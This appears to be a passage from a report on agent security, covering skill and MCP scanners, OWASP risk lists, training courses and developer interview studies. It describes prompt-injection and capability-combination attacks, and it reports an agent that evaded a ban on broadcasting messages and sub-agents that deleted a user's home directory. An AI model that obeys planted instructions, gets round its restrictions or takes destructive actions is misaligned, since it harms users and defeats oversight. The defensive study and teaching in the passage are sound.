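*SkillsMetric* (2026) proposes combining the methods when checking agent skills. A static scanner handles more than 100 skills per second and passes the roughly 2% it can't classify to a language model, which reviews about one per second. A sandbox then limits the damage from anything both miss.

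### Authority stated in ordinary language

A developer can give an agent power through plain-language instructions. For example, a prompt might tell a support agent to issue refunds when a complaint seems justified. A code scanner can find the refund tool, but it can't determine whether the company meant to let the agent make that judgment. *SkillsMetric* describes a similar problem with a command that deletes a project folder. The code is the same whether a user wants to remove old files or an attacker wants to destroy current work.

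Tests show that scanners can miss many malicious skills when the harmful part is in written instructions. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best outside scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. VirusTotal, which checks files with conventional antivirus programs, flagged none, probably because the attacks were hidden in instructions for ordinary-looking work. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that Cisco's skill scanner detected only about 6% of malicious skills, although it raised few false alarms. More sensitive settings didn't solve the problem, because they also flagged more harmless skills.

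These tests measure whether a scanner can recognise malice, but a skill written in good faith can also give an agent a dangerous combination of capabilities. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) warns that screening for threats may miss benign skills with powerful capabilities.

### Tools that change after the scan

A scan covers only the tools that exist when it runs. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes servers that can silently download a modified version after the user has inspected the code. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes tools with hidden instructions that take effect only after a certain number of uses.

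Scanners can detect some changes. Agent Audit compares MCP settings with an earlier baseline, and Invariant Labs issues a warning when a tool's description changes or a skill fetches instructions from the internet. But a server's operator can change the code without changing the description. A team can reduce this risk by fixing the version of each tool it installs and scanning again before it accepts an update. It can't do this for tools on someone else's server, so it depends more on monitoring those after release.

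Even the scan can be risky. A locally installed server runs its startup code as soon as it launches, before anyone uses a tool. If a scanner has to launch the server to get its list of tools, the team should run the scan in a sandbox.

### Risks spread over several agents

Scanning each agent separately can miss a dangerous path between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found one example, boundary laundering, between agents that each ran CaMeL. ACaM can follow some of these paths when it has the whole system's source code. In one of its confirmed attacks, planted text spread to every agent in a system and put the attacker's contact details in the final answer.

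The method does not yet cover agents that different teams build and run separately. Santra and colleagues suggest joining the maps of individual agents, which would require each team to share a description of what its agent can do. If an agent belongs to another company, the developer may have to treat everything it returns as untrusted.

### Reports that developers ignore

Thorough scanners can produce more warnings than a team will read. ACaM found 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection in the 43 agents it scanned, or about 39 per agent. Many agents need to read outside content, so developers can't close all these paths. ACaM also assumes that any untrusted text that reaches the model could influence every tool the model can call. This assumption is sensible for security, but it makes it harder to tell which warnings to address first.

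Scanners may also give developers conflicting advice. *After the Party* (2026) examined three scanners used on OpenClaw's registry of skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings, or 38%. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 81.9% of the skills flagged by at least one of three scanners were flagged by only one. The scanners look for different things, so some disagreement is reasonable, but a developer who wants to release a skill can easily favour the result that allows it.

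A finding also rarely proves that something will go wrong. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scan that finds no approval step before an agent can query customer records. The gap is worth fixing, but a manager facing a deadline can dismiss it because nobody has misused the query yet.

Narrower checks may be easier to enforce. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) tested a scanner for seven kinds of flaw in MCP servers. A reviewer inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found a real problem in only two. A team could block releases on a few dependable rules like these and send less certain findings to a reviewer.

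Developers can still turn the warnings off. Agent Audit can stop a release when it finds a serious flaw, but developers can suppress individual rules or have it report only problems that are new since an earlier scan. MCP-scan lets them approve a tool permanently, and the approved tool then appears in green even if the scan finds a problem. These options help teams deal with known false alarms, but they can hide a real danger when a later change completes a dangerous combination.

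## Courses, exercises and guidance now available

A developer who gets a scanner's warning has to decide whether it is a false alarm or points to a combination of tools that could leak data. Free games, online modules, lists of risks and product documentation help a little with that decision. Most explain prompt injection well and describe many ways to attack an agent, but few require the learner to look at a particular set of tools and decide whether one agent should have them all.

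### Attacking a practice agent

The Secure Code Game is a free series of exercises in which players break into flawed software. GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* introduces the fourth season, which is about agents. Players type ordinary sentences to ProdBot, a deliberately vulnerable coding assistant, and try to get it to reveal the contents of a file called password.txt. The season takes about two hours and requires no experience with AI or programming.

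ProdBot becomes more capable at each of the five levels:

1. It writes and runs commands in a sandbox, which the player tries to escape.
2. It can browse a simulated web of news, finance, sports and shopping sites.
3. It connects to MCP servers for stock quotes, web browsing and cloud backup.
4. It gains approved skills and a memory that lasts between sessions.
5. It coordinates six agents, three MCP servers and three skills, on a platform that supposedly sandboxes every agent and checks all the data.

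Working agents tend to become risky through one useful addition after another, and the game shows players how new attacks become possible as the assistant gains features. But at every level the player is already talking to the agent and wins by reading the password, so the password never has to reach an outsider. Someone could therefore finish the game without learning to ask where an agent can send data, although blocking its ways of sending data out is often the easiest way to make a design safe.

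In earlier seasons, players also repaired what they had broken. In Season 3, for example, they attacked language models and then hardened them. GitHub describes only attacks for Season 4. A repair task would add a lot, because players would have to choose which of ProdBot's abilities to restrict while keeping it useful.

The company hopes the game will build an instinct that helps people review an agent's architecture or decide how much autonomy to give it. More than 10,000 developers have played since March 2023, but that figure covers all the seasons and doesn't measure what they learned.

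### OWASP's ten risks for agents

GitHub's game, Salesforce's training and several commercial courses refer to lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December. More than 100 specialists helped with the list, which is meant as a starting point for people who build, defend or make decisions about agents.

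Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, match most of the entries to a known incident or attack. Sotiropoulos (2026), in the slides *Agentic Security*, gives an example for each one. The examples show how much a combination of capabilities contributes to each risk:

| Entry | What goes wrong | How a combination contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text gives the agent an attacker's goal | An agent reads an outsider's email, has access to private messages and can send a reply |
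| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools harmfully | Permitted tools produce harm when used in sequence |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gets more authority than it should have | One agent's powerful access token leaks to another agent |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component changes the agent's behaviour | A tool's output prompts actions that use the agent's own access to GitHub |
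| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | An agent browses a hostile page and can run what it downloads |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information influences later work | Text saved in one session affects actions in another |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker fakes or alters messages between agents | Agents with different powers trust one another's messages |
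| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through linked agents | Several defence agents act on one false alert and shut down systems |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent persuades a person to approve something harmful | Poisoned memory makes a fraudulent payment look properly checked |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | None is necessary, since one agent able to delete a database is enough |

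Combinations contribute to nearly all the examples, but tool misuse is the only entry that treats the combination itself as the problem. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as cleaning out old items and summarising the result. An attacker's input makes the agent treat current records as old, so it deletes them. It then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data to an outsider. The agent had permission for every step. *Living off the Agent*, a commentary on the entry by the security company Aviatrix, describes such a chain as reaching a result that no single tool had authority to produce.

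The other entries are mostly sorted by how an attack gets in or what fails afterwards, which can teach developers the wrong lesson. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs under supply chain vulnerabilities, although the attack did not exploit a flaw in GitHub's server. A developer who remembers the case as a supply chain problem might check that the server is genuine and up to date, find nothing wrong, and leave the agent's dangerous combination of capabilities in place.

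The list also encourages people to think about how one risk leads to another. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, and finally a person trusting the result. It recommends using the list for threat modelling before deploying any agent. That would help a team trace an attack, but the team would still have to work out which capability to remove.

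Sotiropoulos and colleagues also mention FinBot, OWASP's practice platform. It is a capture-the-flag exercise, a security game that players win by breaking into a system. Like ProdBot, it lets developers practice thinking like an attacker.

### The lethal trifecta in OWASP's list for skills

OWASP has a separate top ten for agent skills. On the project's main page, it uses Willison's trifecta to explain what makes a skill especially dangerous (OWASP, 2026). It adds that most agents in production meet all three conditions, but gives no count. *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, a summary by the training company SecureFlag, repeats the claim and calls it the framework's main focus.

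The ten risks in OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) include malicious skills, compromised registries, misleading descriptions, weak isolation and poor scanning, but not the trifecta. The remedies mostly concern where a skill comes from, whether someone has altered it, and how well the platform contains it.

The third risk, over-privileged skills, comes closest. One example is a weather assistant that reads a file containing all the user's access keys, which it doesn't need for a forecast. Another is a database skill with administrator rights that follows a planted instruction and wipes production data. OWASP recommends that each skill declare the files, network addresses and tools it needs, and that the platform enforce those limits while the skill runs.

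This would stop the weather assistant from reading the keys. But it compares a skill's permissions with its purpose, and some dangerous combinations fit the purpose. The treasury agent in raxIT's demonstration needed to read invoices and make payments, so neither ability was excessive. Checking one skill at a time also can't reveal the kind of harm Xie and colleagues found when they paired skills that were almost harmless alone.

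OWASP's example declaration would make a good exercise. It describes a skill, rated low risk, that may read one settings file, fetch web content and contact one approved domain. Whether the skill has the full trifecta depends on whether the settings file contains anything secret and who can write the content that the domain returns. The declaration has no field for either. Limiting the skill to one domain reduces the danger, but a developer would still have to check both before accepting the rating.

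### Courses that draw on the lists

Salesforce offers a module on its free training site, Trailhead, for people who use agents in ordinary business work. The first unit, *Know the Risks When Using AI Agents*, lists ten risks adapted from OWASP's guidance. They include poisoned memory, stolen identities and attackers who send so many approval requests that tired reviewers accept a dangerous one. Another is tool misuse, where attackers can chain an agent's actions while staying within its permissions. The unit also explains what activists, criminals and governments might want from an attack.

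This unit's stated aims are to identify common risks and describe their effects on a business, so someone who took only this unit would learn a list of risks. The next unit applies threat modelling to real workflows to find where agents connect to data, decisions and people. Learners need to see these connections to notice a bad combination. Salesforce also illustrates the consequences for people outside security with concrete examples, such as a client receiving the wrong invoice or a department's payroll failing to run.

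OWASP's *Training & Certification Program* promises more practice. Its introductory courses are free, and the advanced ones cost up to $199 each. Beginners match risks to five scenarios and look for risks in two pieces of code. They also use an online tool to assess three sample skills, and recommend three improvements to a skill they are given. OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* offers a ten-question assessment of this kind. Later courses include half an hour on threat modelling, permissions and data flow; a lab in which learners repair a skill with three flaws; and three hours on more formal threat modelling.

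These tasks require learners to judge and change something, but the catalogue needs revision because at least four of the ten risks in its table differ from those in the published list. The fifth, for example, is insufficient input validation in the catalogue but unsafe loading of data files in the list. OWASP gives prices and requirements for certificates but no figures on how many people have taken the courses, so the catalogue is better evidence of what OWASP wants to teach than of what anyone has learned.

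Universities provide material for working programmers as well as classes, such as one at the University of Washington. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, published in May 2026 for developer teams, turns advice from NVIDIA's red team into a short set of rules for coding agents. Three are mandatory:

- Block outbound network access by default.
- Prevent the agent from writing files outside its workspace.
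- Never let the agent change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval.

Dartmouth's guidance explains the attack that each rule prevents, so a developer could learn why network access matters so much for an agent that can read passwords. But it contains no exercises, and a developer building a support or invoice agent would have to work out which rules still apply.

### What commercial courses promise

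Security training companies have started selling courses on agents. In *How to Train Developers to Secure AI Agents*, Bhargav (2026) argues that ordinary secure-coding courses teach developers to follow data through a program, but rarely to follow text through a model's context. A programmer who knows how to stop SQL injection may not expect an agent to leak data through a query that is safe from injection.

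Bhargav wants developers to ask whether an agent has more power than the person using it, and whether the code restricts its tools or the prompt only discourages their use. He also warns about systems that put confidential documents and an attacker's text into the same context, because the agent then has two parts of the trifecta and lacks only a way to send data out. These are good points to raise in a design review. The article appears on the website of AppSecEngineer, which sells such training, and Bhargav gives no results from its courses.

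A lesson from Snyk begins with a fictional support agent that can look up customer accounts, search a knowledge base and draft emails for staff to approve. All these tools are legitimate, so the learner has to think about how they are used together. SecureFlag advertises practical labs on agents and MCP, and a tool for threat modelling before any code is written. It says that developers need practice in realistic settings, which is plausible, but it doesn't report whether its customers design safer agents afterwards.

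### Documentation from OpenAI and Google

Many developers will never take a course but will read the instructions for the products they use. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* accompanies Agent Builder, a product for building agents from connected steps. It clearly explains that risk grows when an agent processes arbitrary text that can influence its tool calls. It recommends passing only fixed fields between steps, such as a choice from a short list. It also warns that a model may send too much private data to a connected service even if nobody attacks it.

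Some of the other advice is weaker. In its product documentation, OpenAI tells developers to require approval for every MCP operation, including reads, although Anthropic found that people pay less attention as approval requests accumulate. OpenAI also says there that clearer instructions and examples are the best remedy for mistakes such as an unauthorised refund. Its guide for companies has better advice, which is to have the payment system enforce the refund limit. A developer who reads only the product documentation may trust the prompt too much.

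Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), divides an agent into the part that takes in instructions and surrounding information, the model that plans, the tools and memory it uses, and the part that displays the answer. Developers can use this breakdown to mark where text from strangers enters and where private data is available.

The map is especially helpful for finding ways that data can leave an agent. Google explains that an agent can use tools both to obtain private data and to leak it, for instance by sharing a document, opening a web address or including an image in its answer. A developer counting capabilities could easily leave out displaying an answer because it looks harmless. Google also points out that an attacker may hijack the communication between two agents even if each is secure against direct attack.

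The framework then identifies two broad risks, disclosing sensitive data and taking harmful actions. It recommends user approval, minimal permissions that adapt to the task, and logs of what the agent does. But Google doesn't say when a combination is unacceptable, so two developers could draw the same map and disagree about whether to release the agent. Meta's limit of two properties would give them a firmer answer.

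### Guidance from public bodies

Public bodies have also begun to address agents. In addition to the British warning that prompt injection may never be fully solved, there is now a US request for information about the security of agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, issued it to the public in January 2026, and comments closed on 9 March. According to OWASP, it was the first formal US government request specifically about the security risks of agents. Such a request can inform later guidance, but it doesn't tell developers which designs to avoid or require employers to train them.

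Some of the people who work on official guidance also work on OWASP's lists. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sits on the expert board that reviewed the agentic Top 10. Sotiropoulos, who chaired the list, also wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI security, and NIST hosts his slides. This overlap helps the organisations use consistent terms, but a developer who sees the same categories in several places shouldn't assume that several groups arrived at them independently.

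### What learners get to practise

The main resources differ most in what they ask the learner to do:

| Resource | Audience | Format | Does it teach combinations? | Must learners judge a design? | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Code Game, Season 4 | Developers and beginners | Five attack exercises | Partly, as ProdBot gains abilities | No, they attack one | Player numbers for all seasons |
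| Trailhead module | Business users of agents | Online units | Partly, under tool misuse | The second unit applies threat modelling to workflows | None given |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Builders, security staff and managers | Reference list | Mainly under tool misuse | No | None given |
| OWASP skills Top 10 | Skill developers, platforms and security staff | Reference list | The project page states the trifecta, but the ten risks concern other things | No | None given |
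| OWASP training programme | Developers, security staff and architects | Quizzes, labs and projects | Indirectly, through permissions and data flow | Yes, they assess and repair skills | None given |
| OpenAI's safety page | Users of Agent Builder | Documentation | Yes, for untrusted text and tool calls | No | None given |
| Google's SAIF map | Organisations that build or use models | Annotated diagram | Yes, for data access and ways to leak it | No | None given |
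| Dartmouth's guidance | Teams using coding agents | List of controls | Indirectly, through the reasons for each control | No | None given |

Explanations and exercises mostly come from different sources. Google and OpenAI explain how capabilities combine but set no tasks, while GitHub sets tasks that mainly reward a successful attack. A developer could combine the two into a reasonable course, but would need to know that each is incomplete.

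Learners also get little practice with sound designs. ProdBot players know that every level has a weakness, and learners in OWASP's repair lab know that the skill has three. At work, nobody tells a developer whether there is a flaw to find. Someone trained only on broken agents may become suspicious of everything and block useful work, or may keep looking for a clever attack and miss that an agent simply has too many capabilities. OWASP's assessment of three sample skills could help if at least one of them is safe, but the catalogue doesn't indicate whether any are.

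Almost no existing material has learners reconsider a design they have already accepted. The support agent that became dangerous when a colleague added a web lookup would make a good exercise, and learners would not need to know how to write a prompt injection to do it. They could first decide whether the agent is acceptable while staff send every reply, then decide again after the lookup is added. If they reject the new version, they could choose between dropping the lookup and moving it to a separate agent that has no access to customers' records.

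Course providers could also use such an exercise to assess learners, by showing them several unfamiliar agents, some sound and some dangerous, and counting both the dangers they miss and the good designs they reject. This would be more useful than asking learners to match risks to scenarios, which mostly tests whether they remember the names of the risks.

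## Do developers lack knowledge, or time and authority?

A developer who would do well on a training exercise may still release a dangerous agent because the deadline is close or the risky tool belongs to another team. Teaching a rule or a method of analysis mainly helps developers who don't see the danger. Those who see it but can't act need safe defaults, more time or a manager's support.

Eykholt and colleagues want ready-made protection partly because they think typical developers lack the expertise. In three studies from 2026, however, researchers asked or watched developers and found that many know about the dangers in general but either don't think of them while they work or find acting on them too burdensome.

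### Interviews with 35 developers at IBM

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers' agents did work such as answering customers, running IT systems and handling bank transactions. All 35 developers had already tried to reduce the risks of an agent.

Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles, such as privacy or accountability, that worried them most for their product, and rated the relevance of each risk on a related list. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance and explained the order. Because developers ranked different risks for different products, the explanations are more informative than the rankings.

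Developers then did a bow-tie analysis, using a diagram with a risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They chose a risk their team had tried to reduce, then added the controls that block its causes and those that limit the damage afterwards. Suppose the risk is that a support agent obeys a planted instruction. A hostile email is a cause, and accepting mail only from known senders would be a preventive control. Customer records leaving the company is a consequence, and blocking outside addresses would be a protective control. The interviewer asked what had made each control difficult and what the team had given up for it.

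The developers knew about many of the dangers. Fourteen mentioned leaks of company or personal data, ten mentioned attacks on or damage to the systems an agent connects to, and eight worried that an agent would break its rules. One said that an agent can violate its rules, so the rules "are not really constraints".

But nine of the 35 said agents were too new for their organisation to have settled practices or expertise. One had "zero resources available", and another had no senior colleagues to ask because so few people had built agents. Eight product teams found it hard to separate hype from what agents could really do. Good teaching could supply much of this missing knowledge.

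### Why known risks stayed in the product

Developers also described obstacles that have little to do with knowledge. Twenty-two said controls add engineering work, since someone has to build guardrails and access rules and maintain them as attacks change. Twelve described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance, and ten said the work competed with other business priorities. Nine put the work off under time pressure, especially when models or products changed faster than the team could evaluate safeguards.

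Fifteen described limited ownership of a risk, which covers two situations. In the first, a team depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability. The tool's owners did not consider the repair a priority, so the team had to look for a workaround. More training would not have given that team control of the code. In the second, an engineer working on a banking agent regarded regulatory concerns as somebody else's job, saying, "I'm the tech guy." Education might change that view, but a clear job description would probably change it faster.

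A research scientist's answers show that a developer can know about a danger and still postpone work on it. Testing had shown that an attacker could take over this person's agent and control the system it ran on. The scientist still ranked "exploit trust mismatch" last of five risks because it came later on the road map. The list defines that risk as injection attacks that cross a trust boundary, which is close to prompt injection. However, Lee and colleagues say the answer was about users' trust in the agent, so the scientist may have understood the label differently.

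Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success by making the agent do its task badly (14), putting users off (13), causing failures in live use (12) or breaking regulations (11). One ranked leaks to outside tools first because clients kept asking about them. Not knowing a remedy didn't necessarily lower a risk's priority. Another developer ranked leaks of confidential data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

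### Reducing risk by making agents less agentic

The study's central finding is that developers mostly reduced risk by restricting the qualities that made their products agents. Fifteen developers limited the agent's ability to adapt, for instance by fixing its steps or responses in advance. Eight restricted its tools and surroundings, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier or narrower goals.

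One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries. The agent was more adaptable, but its behavior was harder to repeat reliably, and the team now runs it as a "predefined workflow". Another developer said of restricting tools, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is."

Lee and colleagues present this as a tension that better controls should ease. For security, though, a less agentic design is often the right choice. Several of the IBM developers had independently come to prefer a fixed sequence of steps, as Lynch and Harang recommend. But they usually limited adaptability to make the agent predictable, and a predictable agent can still read emails from strangers, look up private records and send messages.

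Nine developers had built access controls, which in some cases meant giving an agent no more data than its user was allowed to see. One of the nine, a research scientist working on a sales agent, barred it from using the sales database and Google Search together, because the database could contain confidential data that the company had not approved Google Search to receive.

This is the paper's only detailed example of a developer controlling a combination of tools. The scientist had noticed that a search query can leak data, as in the attack on Notion. But the ban covers only one pair of tools, and any other tool that contacts the outside world would need a similar ban. The paper also doesn't specify how the ban was enforced. If it was only an instruction in the prompt, as many of these teams' policies were, a planted instruction might override it.

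Developers had doubts about their other controls too. Thirteen said that mature controls for agents didn't exist yet, and ten struggled to assess the risks. Seventeen worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models. One of them pointed out that a second model adds "another point of failure".

### What the IBM interviews can establish

These counts record how many developers brought up a subject. They are not rates, because the researchers did not ask everyone the same yes-or-no question. Nine developers mentioned time pressure, but the other 26 may also have lacked time. Similarly, 22 mentioned engineering cost and nine mentioned missing guidance, but this does not show that cost is the bigger problem, because the interviewers asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of every control, which would naturally lead people to talk about cost.

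The developers were describing their own work, and the researchers did not test the agents. People may find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit that they didn't understand a risk. All the developers worked for one large company with an ethics board and its own tools for AI governance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting people with experience of reducing risks probably gave them an unusually aware group. The interviews are therefore good evidence that informed developers face other obstacles, but they can't show how many developers elsewhere are uninformed.

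The researchers asked about risks such as leaks and unauthorised use, but did not ask anyone to judge a particular set of tools. Their results therefore don't show whether developers can recognise a risky combination. A developer could rank leaks first and still approve the web lookup that completes the trifecta in a support agent.

### Knowing about security but not asking for it

For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about how they handled security and AI tools. They then watched 14 of them think aloud while doing a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The engineers could build a feature for updating a user's profile, set up a new project, or repair a program that sometimes put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. The instructions didn't mention security.

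Only two of the 14 engineers found a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the profile feature accepted any user ID sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The instructions had put the ID in the request, so the assistant had built roughly what they described. The other engineer fixed the upload program and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. It mentioned attacks that overload a service, which he had not considered. The remaining 12 either didn't check security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

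Most of the 14 participants did not ask for secure code in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. Bappy and colleagues report in several places that none of them mentioned security, but elsewhere they say 12 left it out. They conclude that coding assistants move security from writing code to reviewing it. Engineers who write a function by hand have to think about who may call it, but if they ask an assistant for the function, they can put that off until later, when they may have little time for it.

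The engineers knew enough to ask and had the authority to do so, but they didn't think of it at the right moment. A reminder may therefore be more useful than another lesson. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 web applications generated by two coding tools. Adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements reduced the reported security findings by about a third. A company could put such a paragraph in a shared template so that nobody has to remember it. The company would still have to check the software packages that the tools install to meet the requirements, because those packages can introduce new vulnerabilities.

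### Differences by experience, and improvised precautions

Bappy and colleagues compared three groups of engineers: those who started work before 2022, those who started in 2022 or 2023, and those who started from 2024 onwards, when AI tools were common. In the interviews, more experienced engineers named vulnerabilities more precisely, while junior ones more often described security problems as something to catch in review. In the coding sessions, the two engineers who found unstated problems came from the two earlier groups, but engineers in every group missed problems. The researchers concluded that experience did not reliably predict performance.

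That conclusion is based on two successes, and nobody in the study had more than five years' experience. The groups also don't always match the participants' stated experience. Two people with two years' experience are in the group that supposedly started before 2022, while someone with four years is in the middle group. A larger study with senior engineers might well find a difference.

Several participants had come up with precautions that no employer had taught them. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. Another wrote a configuration file with rules for the agent before starting the task, and a third wanted to approve each change separately. Removing a permission gives the strongest protection of the three, because it doesn't rely on the model following rules or the user catching mistakes.

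The third engineer had four years' experience in machine learning, but he also realised only during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer: "it can do anything it wants". This was the tool's most important capability, and a very short course would have taught him about it.

This evidence relates only indirectly to designing agents, because the participants were using an agent to write ordinary programs. The stakes were also low, and one participant said he would not have accepted the same result at work. Surveys by companies that sell code checks suggest a similar gap in everyday practice. In a Sonar survey described in ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it. In *AI-assisted coding security*, a Pentest-Tools.com survey of 241 developers,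 31% said they didn't have enough time for such a review.

### Teams that accept the danger for speed

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations about building agents for software engineering, and then surveyed 80 more. Some interviewees said their teams had resisted safeguards that might make an agent less effective, even though they understood the risk. One said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

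The interviewees also knew what could go wrong. In one production system, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it evade a ban on broadcasting messages. In another case, an agent launched several thousand sub-agents, which deleted a user's home directory after their contexts overflowed and they lost their instructions. Limits on what the agents could send or delete might have prevented these incidents, but a lesson on prompt injection would not have, because neither involved an attacker.

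In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, restricting permissions or using a sandbox. This suggests that the principle is uncontroversial among people who build such agents. But the questionnaire suggested the idea to them, so the result doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves. It also doesn't show that they apply it at work.

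Lyu and colleagues cover more organisations than the IBM study, but 15 of their 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies. Lyu and colleagues don't count how many interviewees described trading safety for performance. Their study supports the view that some teams knowingly accept the danger, but doesn't show how common this is.

### Nobody in charge of the whole agent

Broader surveys suggest that unclear ownership extends beyond IBM. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that responsibility for what agents can access was fragmented. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among its developers, its deployers, the suppliers of tools and outside services, and its users. This is reasonable because each controls a different part,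 but a dangerous combination can go unnoticed unless one of them is responsible for reviewing all the parts together.

1Password, which sells password and access management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies, as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). Respondents disagreed about who is accountable when an agent causes harm, and 65% thought it should be someone other than the person accountable now. Among the developers, 47% had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output, but 40% let agents keep access to systems and secrets after the task ended.

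Jason Meller of 1Password concludes that developers don't need more training and that the secure option has to become the easy one. The survey partly supports this, since many developers have evidently encountered the problem themselves. But it did not compare training with easier tools, and 1Password sells such tools. A developer who has seen an agent obey a hidden instruction may still not know which capability to remove.

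### Which barriers education could remove

The obstacles in these studies differ in how far teaching could reduce them:

| Barrier | Evidence | What education could do |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance or experienced colleagues | 9 of 35 at IBM | Remove much of it |
| Confusion about what agents can do | 8 of 35 at IBM | Remove much of it |
| Security doesn't come to mind during the work | At least 12 of 14 first prompts | Help a little, but a template or automatic check is more dependable |
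| Controls behave inconsistently | 17 of 35 at IBM | Help where developers can learn to put the limit in ordinary code |
| Controls reduce performance | 12 of 35 at IBM | Help where a better design keeps more of the agent's abilities |
| Controls add engineering work | 22 of 35 at IBM | Help if developers notice the problem early |
| Mature controls don't exist | 13 of 35 at IBM | Little, since this needs research and better products |
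| Someone else owns the risk | 15 of 35 at IBM | Little, unless the developer has wrongly disowned it |
| Time pressure | 9 of 35 at IBM | Little, unless it reaches the people who set deadlines |

Knowledge at the design stage can save some of the time that developers say they lack, because a risky design takes less work to fix when somebody notices the danger early. If the developer of the support agent recognises the problem before adding the web lookup, the fix is easy. Once customers depend on the lookup, the team may have to build and maintain a filter, an approval step and monitoring.

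Understanding the risks can also help developers argue for more time and authority. A developer who can explain that a stranger's email could make the agent send out the customer list has a better case for delaying a release than one with a general worry about AI security. The manager still has to be willing to listen. Lee and colleagues suggest that developer education use stories about the people affected, but they expect this to work only where leaders give reducing risk the same priority as commercial goals.

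## Does teaching change what developers decide?

A lesson on agent security is useful only if people approve or build different agents afterwards. Researchers at the University of Washington taught such a lesson in spring 2026, but they recorded what students said about it rather than what students decided. Other researchers have run better-controlled experiments that measured what programmers did after training or a warning, but those experiments covered ordinary programming. Both kinds of evidence help, but neither yet shows whether teaching changes developers' decisions about agents.

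### A class on approving agent skills

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes an activity for 12 senior undergraduates and 10 graduate students in two cybersecurity courses. The students could review code and had used AI to build web applications, but their courses had not yet covered agents. Over two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they imagined browsing a marketplace and decided whether to install each of three agent skills.

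The researchers made every skill useful, because students would reject one that offered no benefit. They also gave each skill a harmless script and put the risk in SKILL.md, the file of written instructions and settings that the agent follows.

| Skill | Useful job | Risky authority | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reminder | Saves assignment requirements for later sessions | Adds text to its own SKILL.md, which the agent treats as instructions | Save the reminders in a different file |
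| Approval shortcut | Reduces repeated confirmations during formatting and light cleanup | Acts without asking, and treats related follow-up actions as approved | List every action the agent may take without asking |
| Background reminder | Keeps track of unfinished coursework | Keeps the agent running after the session ends, with access to the user's notes | Make the reminders optional and set an end date |

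Students filled in a four-step worksheet. They identified the skill's purpose and parts (scope), read the files to find out what the agent could do (evidence), explained how this could harm the user (risk), and chose to approve the skill, require changes or reject it (recommendation). A student who required changes had to name the instruction or setting to revise. Students also compared installing the skill with sending the same instructions once as a prompt. Unlike a prompt, which covers one request, an installed skill stays in effect until the user removes it.

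Students wrote down a first verdict before running Agent Audit, the static scanner, which reported exactly one problem in each skill. They could then revise their verdict before discussing it with classmates. Wen and colleagues chose this order so that the scanner would not replace the students' own judgment. Some students used the scanner's finding to question their first answer, but others only copied it down.

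### What the students reported

The most useful finding, from observing the class, was that students who found nothing wrong with a skill's script tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. They needed guidance to ask what they would be authorising the agent to do. A developer makes a similar mistake by approving each of an agent's tools because its code is sound.

Eleven of the 22 students answered a survey before and after the activity. Their confidence rose on all four statements, which they rated from 1 to 5:

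| The student can... | Average before | Average after | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a review workflow to a skill | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3 | 11 |
| Identify relevant evidence | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4 | 9 |
| Explain concerns using that evidence | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5 | 11 |
| Decide what should happen before installation | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6 | 11 |

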